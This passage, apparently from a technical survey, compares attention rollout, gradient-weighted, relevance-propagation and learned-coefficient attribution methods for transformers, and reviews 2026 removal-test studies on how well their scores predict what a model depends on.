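GlobEnc and ALTI still multiply matrices with no negative entries, so a path can add to an input's score but cannot subtract what another path has added.

In the earlier example with cancelling paths, tokens 2 and 3 both carry token 1's value to token 4. Token 4 adds one copy and subtracts the other, so token 1 has no effect on the final value of 12.

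The table shows both kinds of score for this example, with lengths scaled to sum to 1. The last column keeps the signs and divides each contribution by the total.

| Input | Contribution to the final 12 | Vector lengths | ALTI | Signed shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Token 3 | −1 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Token 4 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

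Using vector lengths gives token 1 even more credit than the 0.25 from ordinary rollout. ALTI sets token 3's negative contribution in layer 2 to zero, which removes the path that would have cancelled token 1's credit.

Signed shares are correct here, but they can become unstable. If one token contributes 1,000 and another −999, the output is 1 and the shares are 1,000 and −999. A small change in either contribution would change the shares greatly. This is one reason methods limit or discard negative numbers.

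Scores for token pairs also cannot show which part of a vector a later layer uses. In the earlier three-token example, token 2's vector is (3, 4), where the 4 came from token 1, and layer 2 passes on only (3, 0). If token 1 gets credit for 4/7 of token 2's vector, multiplying the layers' scores gives token 1 4/7 of whatever credit token 2 receives, even though layer 2 passes on none of token 1's content. Fixing this requires tracing the contents of the vectors back from the output.

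### Making the scores depend on the class

None of the methods so far uses the class that the user wants explained. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf introduced this dependence through gradients. For each attention weight, they calculate how much the score of the chosen class would change if that weight changed slightly. Each layer's matrix becomes

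Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

where ∇A contains the gradients, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and ⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. R is a relevance score for each attention weight, computed backwards from the output. The method multiplies these matrices and reads the [CLS] row. For a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the gradients differ between the two classes, and so do the heat maps.

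The researchers tested the method on a vision transformer by masking 10% to 90% of the pixels in each image and averaging the model's accuracy over that range. Masking the highest-scoring pixels first should lower accuracy the most, and masking the lowest-scoring pixels first should lower it the least.

| Method | Highest first (lower is better) | Lowest first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 24.0 | 45.6 |
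| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 |
| Gradient-weighted, last layer only | 18.0 | 52.4 |
| Gradient-weighted, all layers | 17.0 | 54.2 |

Using only the last layer works nearly as well as using all layers. The researchers concluded that most of the advantage comes from combining gradients with relevance, not from the rollout step.

Their later method, Generic Attention-model Explainability (GAE), is simpler. Chefer and colleagues drop R and use the attention weights themselves:

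Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

GAE starts with the identity matrix and replaces the running result R with R + ĀR at each layer, which is equivalent to multiplying the matrices I + Ā across layers. To compute each entry of Ā, it multiplies each head's attention weight by its gradient, replaces negative products with 0, and averages over the heads. For example, if one head has a weight of 0.4 and a gradient of 0.5, and another has a weight of 0.6 and a gradient of −0.3, the products are 0.2 and −0.18. The second becomes 0, so the average is 0.1.

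GAE also works for models that combine text with images and for encoder-decoder models, which the earlier method did not cover. But like ALTI, it discards evidence against the output. In the example with cancelling paths, it would keep token 1's positive path and delete the negative one.

### What GAE computes in practice

Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, argue that the multiplication across layers has almost no effect. For three layers, GAE's product is

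(I + Ā₃)(I + Ā₂)(I + Ā₁) = I + (Ā₁ + Ā₂ + Ā₃) + (Ā₃Ā₂ + Ā₃Ā₁ + Ā₂Ā₁) + Ā₃Ā₂Ā₁

The terms in the first bracket after I involve one attention step each, and the rest involve two or three. Cui and Fan call the one-step terms "first-order", referring to the number of attention steps and not to having one score per input.

They computed these terms for a small network with a [CLS] token and two patches. In the [CLS] row, the one-step terms gave the patches 0.0472 and 0.0496, while all the longer terms together added only 0.0010 and 0.0013.

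To see whether real models behave the same way, Cui and Fan computed all the gradient-weighted attention values of a 12-layer vision transformer for 5,000 photographs. The mean was 0.0000212, and only 1,066 of the 2.3 billion values reached 0.1. If every value equalled the mean, terms with two or more steps would add about 2% to the one-step terms. This estimate is rough because the actual values are very uneven. However, the removal test also suggests that these longer terms add little, since adding up the layers' matrices gave nearly the same removal curves as the full method.

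GAE hardly follows any paths with more than one step in this model, so it produces little multi-hop leakage. But this brings back the problem that rollout was meant to solve. When [CLS] attends to a position in the tenth layer, GAE credits the patch at that position, even if most of the information there came from other patches.

The product also has no clear meaning. A gradient-weighted attention value estimates how much one link contributes to the output, so it is in the same units as the output. If a model predicts length in metres, the one-step terms are in metres, the two-step terms in square metres and the three-step terms in cubic metres. GAE adds these terms, so switching the output from metres to centimetres could change which input ranks first.

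Cui and Fan show how large this effect can be by multiplying the small network's inputs by 10,000 while keeping its attention weights fixed. The longer terms then dominate, and the second patch's lead over the first grows from 6% to 79%.

The argument is less complete for models that also use attention between two inputs, such as text and an image. Cui and Fan also report small average values for two of these models. But Chefer and colleagues anticipated that gradients would shrink the scores, and they rescale each row of the accumulated self-attention scores to sum to 1 before combining the two inputs. So small values alone do not show that longer paths have no effect in these models.

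As a replacement, Cui and Fan propose computing Integrated Gradients scores at the input to every attention layer and adding up each position's scores across layers. This avoids multiplying contributions, but it still treats a position in an upper layer as if it contained only its original patch. They give examples but don't run a removal test, because they consider such tests flawed.

### Passing relevance through the whole network

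Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output's score and divides it among the numbers that produced it, one operation at a time, back to the model's input. In a linear step, each input receives relevance in proportion to its signed contribution, so relevance can be negative and opposite contributions can cancel.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, added rules for the parts of a transformer that are not linear. Normalisation and the feed-forward part's activation function pass relevance on unchanged. Attention multiplies weights by value vectors, so AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each. For weights A, values V and output O, the share of one weight is

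R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji V_ip R(O_jp) / (2 O_jp)

In the earlier example, the products of weights and values are 2, −1.2 and 0.2, so the output is 1. If the output's relevance is also 1, the values receive relevance scores of 1, −0.6 and 0.1, and so do the weights.

The weights' half then goes back through the softmax to the scores x that produced them:

R(x_i) = x_i (R_i − s_i Σ_j R_j)

Here s_i is the attention weight and R_i the relevance it received. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the weights' relevance is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the scores receive −0.13, 0.06 and 0. Achtibat and colleagues assign most of the relevance to a constant instead of any input, reasoning that softmax gives positive weights even when all scores are zero.

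The whole procedure takes about as much computation as one backward pass. The table shows the researchers' results from removing inputs, measured as the area between the curve for removing the least relevant inputs first and the curve for removing the most relevant first. A larger area is better. CP-LRP is an earlier variant that treats attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance through the value vectors.

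| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | Llama 2-7B, IMDb | Llama 2-7B, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| GAE | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 6.06 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Rollout did worse than random scores on the language model. AttnLRP did best on all three, although GAE came fairly close on Wikipedia. In vision transformers, both LRP variants needed an extra rule to reduce noise, and users have to adjust its setting for good results.

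### Equivalent networks, different scores

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* that AttnLRP's rule for products has a basic flaw. They use the function y = x₁x₂x₃, which equals 24 at the inputs 2, 3 and 4. A network can compute it by starting with the product of the first two inputs or the product of the last two.

| Calculation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
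|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

In the first network, the final multiplication gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, which passes 6 each to x₁ and x₂. The second network does the reverse. The two networks have the same output for every input, so their scores differ only because of the order of calculation. A network that multiplied all three inputs in one step would give each of them 8.

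Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24. These three effects sum to 72, so scores that divide 24 among the inputs cannot match them all. This is another example of the loss from first-order scores, since the output depends on all three inputs together.

You et al. also built two equivalent image classifiers whose attention had no softmax, which let them change the order of the matrix products. The AttnLRP scores of the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, and neither set had much correlation with the effect of removing single pixels (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but their correlation with the removal effects was −0.37. A method can therefore give equivalent networks identical scores without being faithful.

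In an ordinary transformer, the softmax comes between the two products, so one cannot reorder them this way. You et al. suspect that the problem persists there but do not demonstrate it. They did find evidence that the softmax rule causes errors of its own. In BERT on the SST film reviews, AttnLRP's scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the effect of masking single words, compared with 0.52 for CP-LRP, which skips the softmax. The improvement came mainly from the middle and later layers. On IMDb, the two variants were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26.

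These results do not show which variant is better. CP-LRP ignores any influence a word has through its effect on where attention goes. AttnLRP did slightly better on SST when the researchers removed words in order of their scores.

### Signed paths through the network

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) also assigns credit along paths, but the credit can be positive or negative. Its method, UNPACK, fixes the attention weights and feed-forward neuron activations at their values for the given input. It then works backwards from the output's score, dividing it among the attention heads, feed-forward parts and input tokens that contributed to it. At each head, it sends a third of the credit back through the queries, a third through the keys and a third through the values.

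This correction addresses two causes of leakage by letting positive and negative paths cancel and by giving a vector's content no credit through the value path if the next head discards it. In the three-token example, layer 2 passes on none of the content that came from token 1, so token 1 gets no credit through the value path.

Some leakage can remain in earlier layers because UNPACK divides the credit a head receives according to the head's whole output, even if later components used only part of it. Suppose one token contributes (4, 0) and another (0, 3), for an output of (4, 3), and the next layer uses only the first number. UNPACK takes the dot product of each contribution with the whole output, which gives 16 and 9. The second token therefore gets 36% of the credit (9/25), although its content had no further effect.

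In a test that removed input tokens, UNPACK performed comparably to dedicated attribution methods such as AttnLRP. Chen and colleagues also tested it on a task where GPT-2 small reads two names, then one of them again, and has to complete the text with the other. UNPACK found the connections between heads that earlier experiments had identified by intervening on the model. But parts of the first layer received high credit whether or not the prompt contained the task. The researchers compare these parts to a constant term, and warn that a component can contribute to the output without causing the model to choose one answer over another.

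### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang and colleagues do not follow the computation at all. Their method, AT2, learns from measured removals how much to rely on each head. The score of a sentence or other source s is

τ(s) = Σ_ℓ Σ_h θ_ℓh · Attn_ℓh(s)

where Attn_ℓh(s) is the attention that s receives from the answer in head h of layer ℓ, and θ_ℓh is the head's learned coefficient. Suppose two heads have coefficients of 3 and 0.1. A sentence that receives attention of 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.61, and one that receives 0.05 and 0.6 scores 0.21. Averaging the heads would have put the second sentence first.

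To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and made 32 altered versions of each, hiding each token with a probability of one half. They chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted how the probability of the original answer changed. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but it only has to be done once. The usual alternative fits new scores for every answer, which takes at least 32 runs each time, so AT2 needs fewer runs overall after about 2,000 answers.

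AT2 was about as accurate as this alternative with many removals, and consistently more accurate than gradients or average attention. The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a reasoning model, with answers based on documents or on the model's own intermediate thoughts. Coefficients learned from general examples worked about as well as those learned for a specific task. AT2 has an advantage in these tests because it learns from the same kind of removal that they use.

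Scoring a new answer with AT2 takes less than half the time of one run of the model, even when the software has to recompute the attention weights. In a question-answering task with many irrelevant passages, keeping only the passages that AT2 ranked highest improved the answers.

AT2 adds up single attention steps, so it cannot produce multi-hop leakage. It also avoids the bias from counting paths, as RIFT does by scoring only the best path. But each head has the same coefficient for every prompt, so AT2 cannot show that a head's information supported one answer and opposed another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights do not capture interactions between tokens. They also note that attention may reflect words that were likely but not chosen. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, and AT2 cannot separate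 the two.

None of these methods scores the joint effect of several inputs. The table shows how each handles the other factors rollout omits.

| Method | Value vectors | Residual connection | Feed-forward part | Choice of output | Opposite contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-weighted attention | Length | Left out | Left out | Ignored | Cancel only between heads |
| GlobEnc | Length | Measured | Mostly left out | Ignored | Cancel only between heads |
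| ALTI | Length and direction | Measured | Left out | Ignored | Cancel only between heads |
| GAE | Through gradients | Fixed | Through gradients | Included | Negative ones set to zero |
| AttnLRP | Included | Measured | Included | Included | Can cancel |
| UNPACK | Included | Measured | Included | Included | Can cancel |
| AT2 | Only through head coefficients | Only through head coefficients | Only through head coefficients | Only which part of the answer | One fixed sign per head |

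## How well the scores predict the effect of removing inputs

Most of the removal tests of rollout described so far come from researchers proposing a replacement for it. Several 2026 studies compare rollout or raw attention with other methods in new settings, and the attention-based scores rank anywhere from near the best to the worst. Both the models and the tests contribute to these differences.

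### Wafer maps and product photographs

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, report one of the best results for rollout. They trained a small 12-layer vision transformer to classify maps of semiconductor wafers as one of eight kinds of defect pattern or "none". Each map is a 64 × 64 grid that shows which chips on the wafer failed. In their deletion test, where a lower score is better, they set pixels to zero, the value of the empty background.

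They also tested a vision transformer on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of industrial products. The model was pretrained on ImageNet, and they fine-tuned it to separate good products from defective ones.

| Scores for the vision transformer | Wafer maps | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.656 |
| Rollout | 0.221 | 0.770 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.367 | 0.857 |
| Random order | 0.480 | – |
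| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | – |

The wafer figure for last-layer attention is an average over three trained networks. Rollout averaged 0.211 over the same three. The other wafer figures come from one of these networks. RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, runs the model on thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and gives a pixel a high score if the class probability tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

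On the wafer maps, rollout found pixels that the model depended on. Removing the 10% of pixels it scored highest lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.49 on average. Last-layer attention did much worse, so combining the layers helped. RISE did better than rollout, but it has an advantage in this test because it computes its scores from the same kind of masking.

Rollout's lead over Grad-CAM is weaker evidence, because Grad-CAM's near-random score may come from how Jia and colleagues applied it. Grad-CAM weights a layer's output vectors by their gradients, and they applied it to the transformer's last layer. If the classifier uses only the [CLS] vector, the patches' output vectors at that layer have no gradient, so the map is blank. One of their illustrations shows a blank Grad-CAM map for the transformer. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues,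 2026) avoids this problem by using the vectors that enter the last layer.

Jia and colleagues describe the MVTec result as a reversal. On the wafer maps, the transformer with rollout had a better deletion score than three other networks with Grad-CAM, which scored 0.43 to 0.54. On MVTec it had the worst score, 0.770 against 0.413 to 0.671. But for the transformer, the methods rank in the same order on both datasets: RISE, rollout, last-layer attention. Only the comparison between networks reversed, and a deletion score also depends on how quickly a network's confidence falls when any pixels are missing. With RISE on MVTec, for example, scores ranged from 0.656 to 0.938 across the four networks.

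The MVTec test may also be flawed, because all its test images showed defective products and a blacked-out region may itself look like a defect. For one network, RISE scored 0.938 on deletion and 0.937 on insertion, so the network's confidence in a defect was about the same whether RISE's top-ranked pixels were removed first or last. For the transformer, the insertion test reversed the order of the two best methods, with 0.855 for rollout and 0.792 for RISE (higher is better).

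### Stable but nearly flat maps on ImageNet

Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on eight image classifiers, using 1,000 photographs from a version of ImageNet in which objects are outlined. Rollout needs a [CLS] token and attention between all patches, so they could apply it to only one classifier, ViT-B/16.

Rollout was the most stable of the 13 methods on this model. Small changes to the image altered its maps by 0.090 on the stability measure, and those of RISE, the next most stable, by 0.186. But rollout's maps were nearly flat, and a map that was the same for every image would be perfectly stable. Rollout's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the box around the object in 64% of images, compared with about 61% for a random pixel.

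Their first removal measure, faithfulness correlation, blanks out 20 random sets of 224 pixels and correlates the sets' total scores with the resulting changes in the output. Rollout averaged −0.023. This is little evidence for or against rollout, because every method on every model scored between −0.072 and 0.085. A statistical test of the 11 methods that work on all eight models found no evidence of a difference between them (p = 0.57).

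The settings may explain this, since each set contains less than half a percent of the image's pixels and removing it may hardly affect the output. The correlations also varied between images, with a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25. Correlating 20 pairs of unrelated numbers would give about the same spread, 1/√19 ≈ 0.23.

A second measure, the faithfulness estimate, removes 448 pixels at a time. Rollout had the lowest value of the 13 methods on ViT-B/16, at −0.120, and RISE had the highest, at 0.089. A negative value means that removing pixels with higher scores tended to change the output less. This is only weak evidence against rollout, because the differences between methods on this measure fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055).

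Rollout's maps were nearly flat for ViT-B/16 but had distinct hot spots for the wafer transformer. Both models have 12 layers, so depth alone cannot explain the difference. Jia and colleagues suggest that training from scratch on a narrow task produces attention that matches the task better than attention carried over from ImageNet. Neither study tests this by training the same network both ways.

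### Questions about images

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, tested attribution in vision-language models, which are decoders. Their main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered questions from six benchmarks and wrote out its reasoning. They kept each response fixed, removed parts of the input in about 20 steps and measured the probability that the model still assigned to the response. They removed image patches by blurring them and question tokens by replacing them with padding tokens.

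The table gives averages over the six benchmarks. VTRACE is the researchers' own method.

| Inputs removed | Test | Rollout | AttnLRP | VTRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image patches | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Image patches | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Patches and question | Insertion | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Patches and question | Deletion | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

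Rollout matched AttnLRP when the test inserted image patches, and it ranked second of eight methods on two benchmarks. It ranked last or second to last on five of the six benchmarks when the test deleted patches and question tokens together.

Rollout's rank also changed with the model. On InternVL3.5-8B, rollout scored higher than AttnLRP at inserting image patches on all three benchmarks tested, and on a set of visual puzzles it even scored higher than VTRACE (0.622 to 0.617). But when patches and question tokens were ranked together on MMStar, a benchmark of general visual questions, rollout scored only 0.537 and AttnLRP 0.693. On the 2-billion-parameter model from the same family, the two were almost equal, with rollout at 0.686 and AttnLRP at 0.694.

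Ranking patches and words together requires scores on a common scale. In these prompts the image comes before the question, so rollout's preference for early tokens may rank patches above words regardless of their content. To set a common scale, VTRACE replaces the whole image, the whole question and then both with padding, and uses the resulting drops in probability to divide the total credit between the image and the question.

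VTRACE also adds up paths, but its paths run from token to token through the written reasoning instead of from layer to layer. Without this step, its insertion score for patches and question together fell from 0.610 to 0.470. In the decoder experiments of Jin and colleagues, by contrast, adding up paths caused most of rollout's disadvantage. The two results are compatible because VTRACE's score for each pair of tokens takes account of the direction of the value vectors, and because VTRACE explains a long response in which early reasoning affects later words.

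### Attention maps as hints for a translator

Raw attention did very well in a different kind of test. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) took attribution maps from a trained translation model, the teacher, and gave them to a new model, the student. Each map has a score for every pair of a source token and a translation token. For raw attention, they averaged the weights over all heads and layers. They trained students on 220,000 sentence pairs per language, combining each map with the attention scores in the student's encoder.

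The table shows how well the students translated from German to English when the maps multiplied their attention scores. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. Value zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much another token's vector changes.

| Maps given to the student | BLEU, Marian-MT as teacher | BLEU, mBART as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 26.1 |
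| Raw attention | 45.8 | 39.0 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 35.4 | 28.8 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 24.9 |

With mBART, raw attention maps helped only when multiplied with the scores. Adding the maps to the scores, averaging the two or replacing the scores with the maps lowered BLEU by 1.1 to 1.9 points. mBART's attention gives high values to the last source token, which looks like an attention sink.

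These gains are better evidence that the maps contain useful information than that they faithfully explain the teacher. Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the maps from the reference translation and gave them to the student during both training and testing. Each map therefore contains the length of the reference and roughly which source word each reference word comes from. A bilingual person could draw a map with the same information, and it would probably help the student too, even though it would contain nothing about how the teacher works.

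The maps helped in the encoder, which supports the same conclusion. Attention there relates source tokens to each other, so a map between source and translation loses its original meaning. Such a map does fit the decoder's attention to the source, but when Nourbakhsh and colleagues added the maps there, raw attention from Marian-MT lowered the German–English score with all four ways of combining them, by up to 10.1 points. They suspect that the student's translation drifts away from the reference, so the map no longer matches the words the student is producing.

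They also trained another transformer to reproduce the maps, and found that the maps it reproduced most accurately were the ones that helped students most. But a map can be easy to learn without being faithful, and attention maps have an advantage in a test that feeds them back into attention. As with retraining on masked data, the new model's performance cannot show what the original model's output depended on.

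### What goes in place of a removed input

Removal tests measure dependence on the inputs more directly, but the result depends on what replaces the removed inputs. When Jia and colleagues blurred wafer pixels instead of setting them to zero, rollout's deletion score, where lower is better, rose from 0.221 to 0.693. The best score was now 0.559, from Grad-CAM on one of the other networks. They suggest that blurring a compact cluster of failed chips leaves enough of it visible for the model to recognise, which would penalise a map that had correctly located the cluster. They give no random baseline for the blurred test, so it is unclear whether rollout still beat chance.

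Setting pixels to zero is not neutral either, because it can produce wafer images unlike any in the training data. Hooker and colleagues demonstrated this problem with photographs. A ranking of methods is therefore much stronger evidence if it holds for several ways of replacing pixels than if it holds for only one.

### How much a test removes

A test can also favour a method because it removes more or less input for that method than for others. Some "soft" tests keep each word with a probability equal to its score, to avoid the abrupt changes of ordinary deletion. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that such a test keeps more words for a method with higher average scores. The output stays closer to the original, so the method looks better even if its ranking of the words is no better. If the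 test removes words in proportion to their scores, it removes more words for the same method, which again looks better.

For example, suppose method A gives four words the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and method B gives them 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36. Both put the words in the same order, but A keeps 3 words on average and B only 2.3. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed share π:

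(1/m) Σ_i s_i^α = π

Here m is the number of words and s_i is the score of word i. With π = 0.75, method A needs α = 1 and method B needs α = 0.5, which makes the two lists identical. Repeating the test for different values of π shows whether a method identifies a few words that suffice on their own or a larger group that matters together. On Llama and Mistral models, no method was consistently the best at finding words that suffice.

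The correction matters for rollout because rollout scores sum to 1. With 100 words, the average score is 0.01, so a soft test without the correction would keep about one word. The correction fixes this, but it doesn't help when all the scores are equal, because raising them to a power leaves them equal and the test still keeps words at random.

Huang and Chan also separate two effects of removing a word. In one version of their test, the model recalculates its attention weights for the altered text. The other version keeps the original weights, so the output changes mainly because the removed word's content is missing. Most removal tests recalculate the weights, whereas rollout treats them as fixed, which is another reason their results can disagree.

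### Redundant inputs

Inputs that can stand in for each other cause further disagreement. Suppose a review contains the phrases "not good" and "hardly funny". A classifier gives a 0.9 probability that the review is negative if at least one phrase is complete, and 0.1 otherwise. Removing any single word has no effect, because the other phrase remains. Someone who tested the words by removing one at a time would conclude that none of the four matters.

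Deletion and insertion tests remove or add words cumulatively, so they detect the phrases, but each gives its best score to a different ranking. The table gives the average probability over the five stages, from no words changed to all four changed.

| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| not, good, hardly, funny | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| not, hardly, good, funny | 0.42 | 0.42 |

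The first ranking is better for insertion because adding its top two words completes one phrase, while the second is better for deletion because removing its top two words breaks both phrases. Both rankings are reasonable, so a method can do well on one test and poorly on the other without any error in its scores.

Photographs contain a lot of redundancy, since neighbouring patches often show parts of the same object. In their case studies, Yuan and colleagues compare heat maps with a reference map made by blurring one patch at a time. If the model can recognise an object from any few of its patches, all the object's patches will have low values in the reference map, and a heat map that highlights the whole object will look wrong by comparison.

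### Using a rollout map

For the wafer transformer, a user can reasonably infer that the regions rollout ranks highest usually affect the prediction. Even for this model, reliability varies by defect class. The average deletion score was 0.073 for defects in the centre of the wafer and 0.348 for scratches.

That conclusion does not carry over to another model or task. Rollout did no better than raw attention for RhythmFormer and far worse than a best-path score in Jin and colleagues' decoders. A new model would need its own removal test before anyone relies on rollout, using typical inputs and more than one replacement for the removed parts. In that test, rollout should at least beat a random order and last-layer attention. In a decoder, it should also beat a ranking by position alone, because much of its score may reflect position.

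A method that does well on average can still produce a misleading map for a particular input. To check an important decision, the user can replace the highlighted region with other content and run the model again. This takes one extra run per replacement, compared with 4,000 for RISE in Jia and colleagues' tests. If the model's score for its original prediction drops sharply under several different replacements, that is good evidence that the model used the region. If the prediction does not change, the region may be irrelevant, or other parts of the input may supply the same evidence. To find out which, the user would have to remove those parts too.
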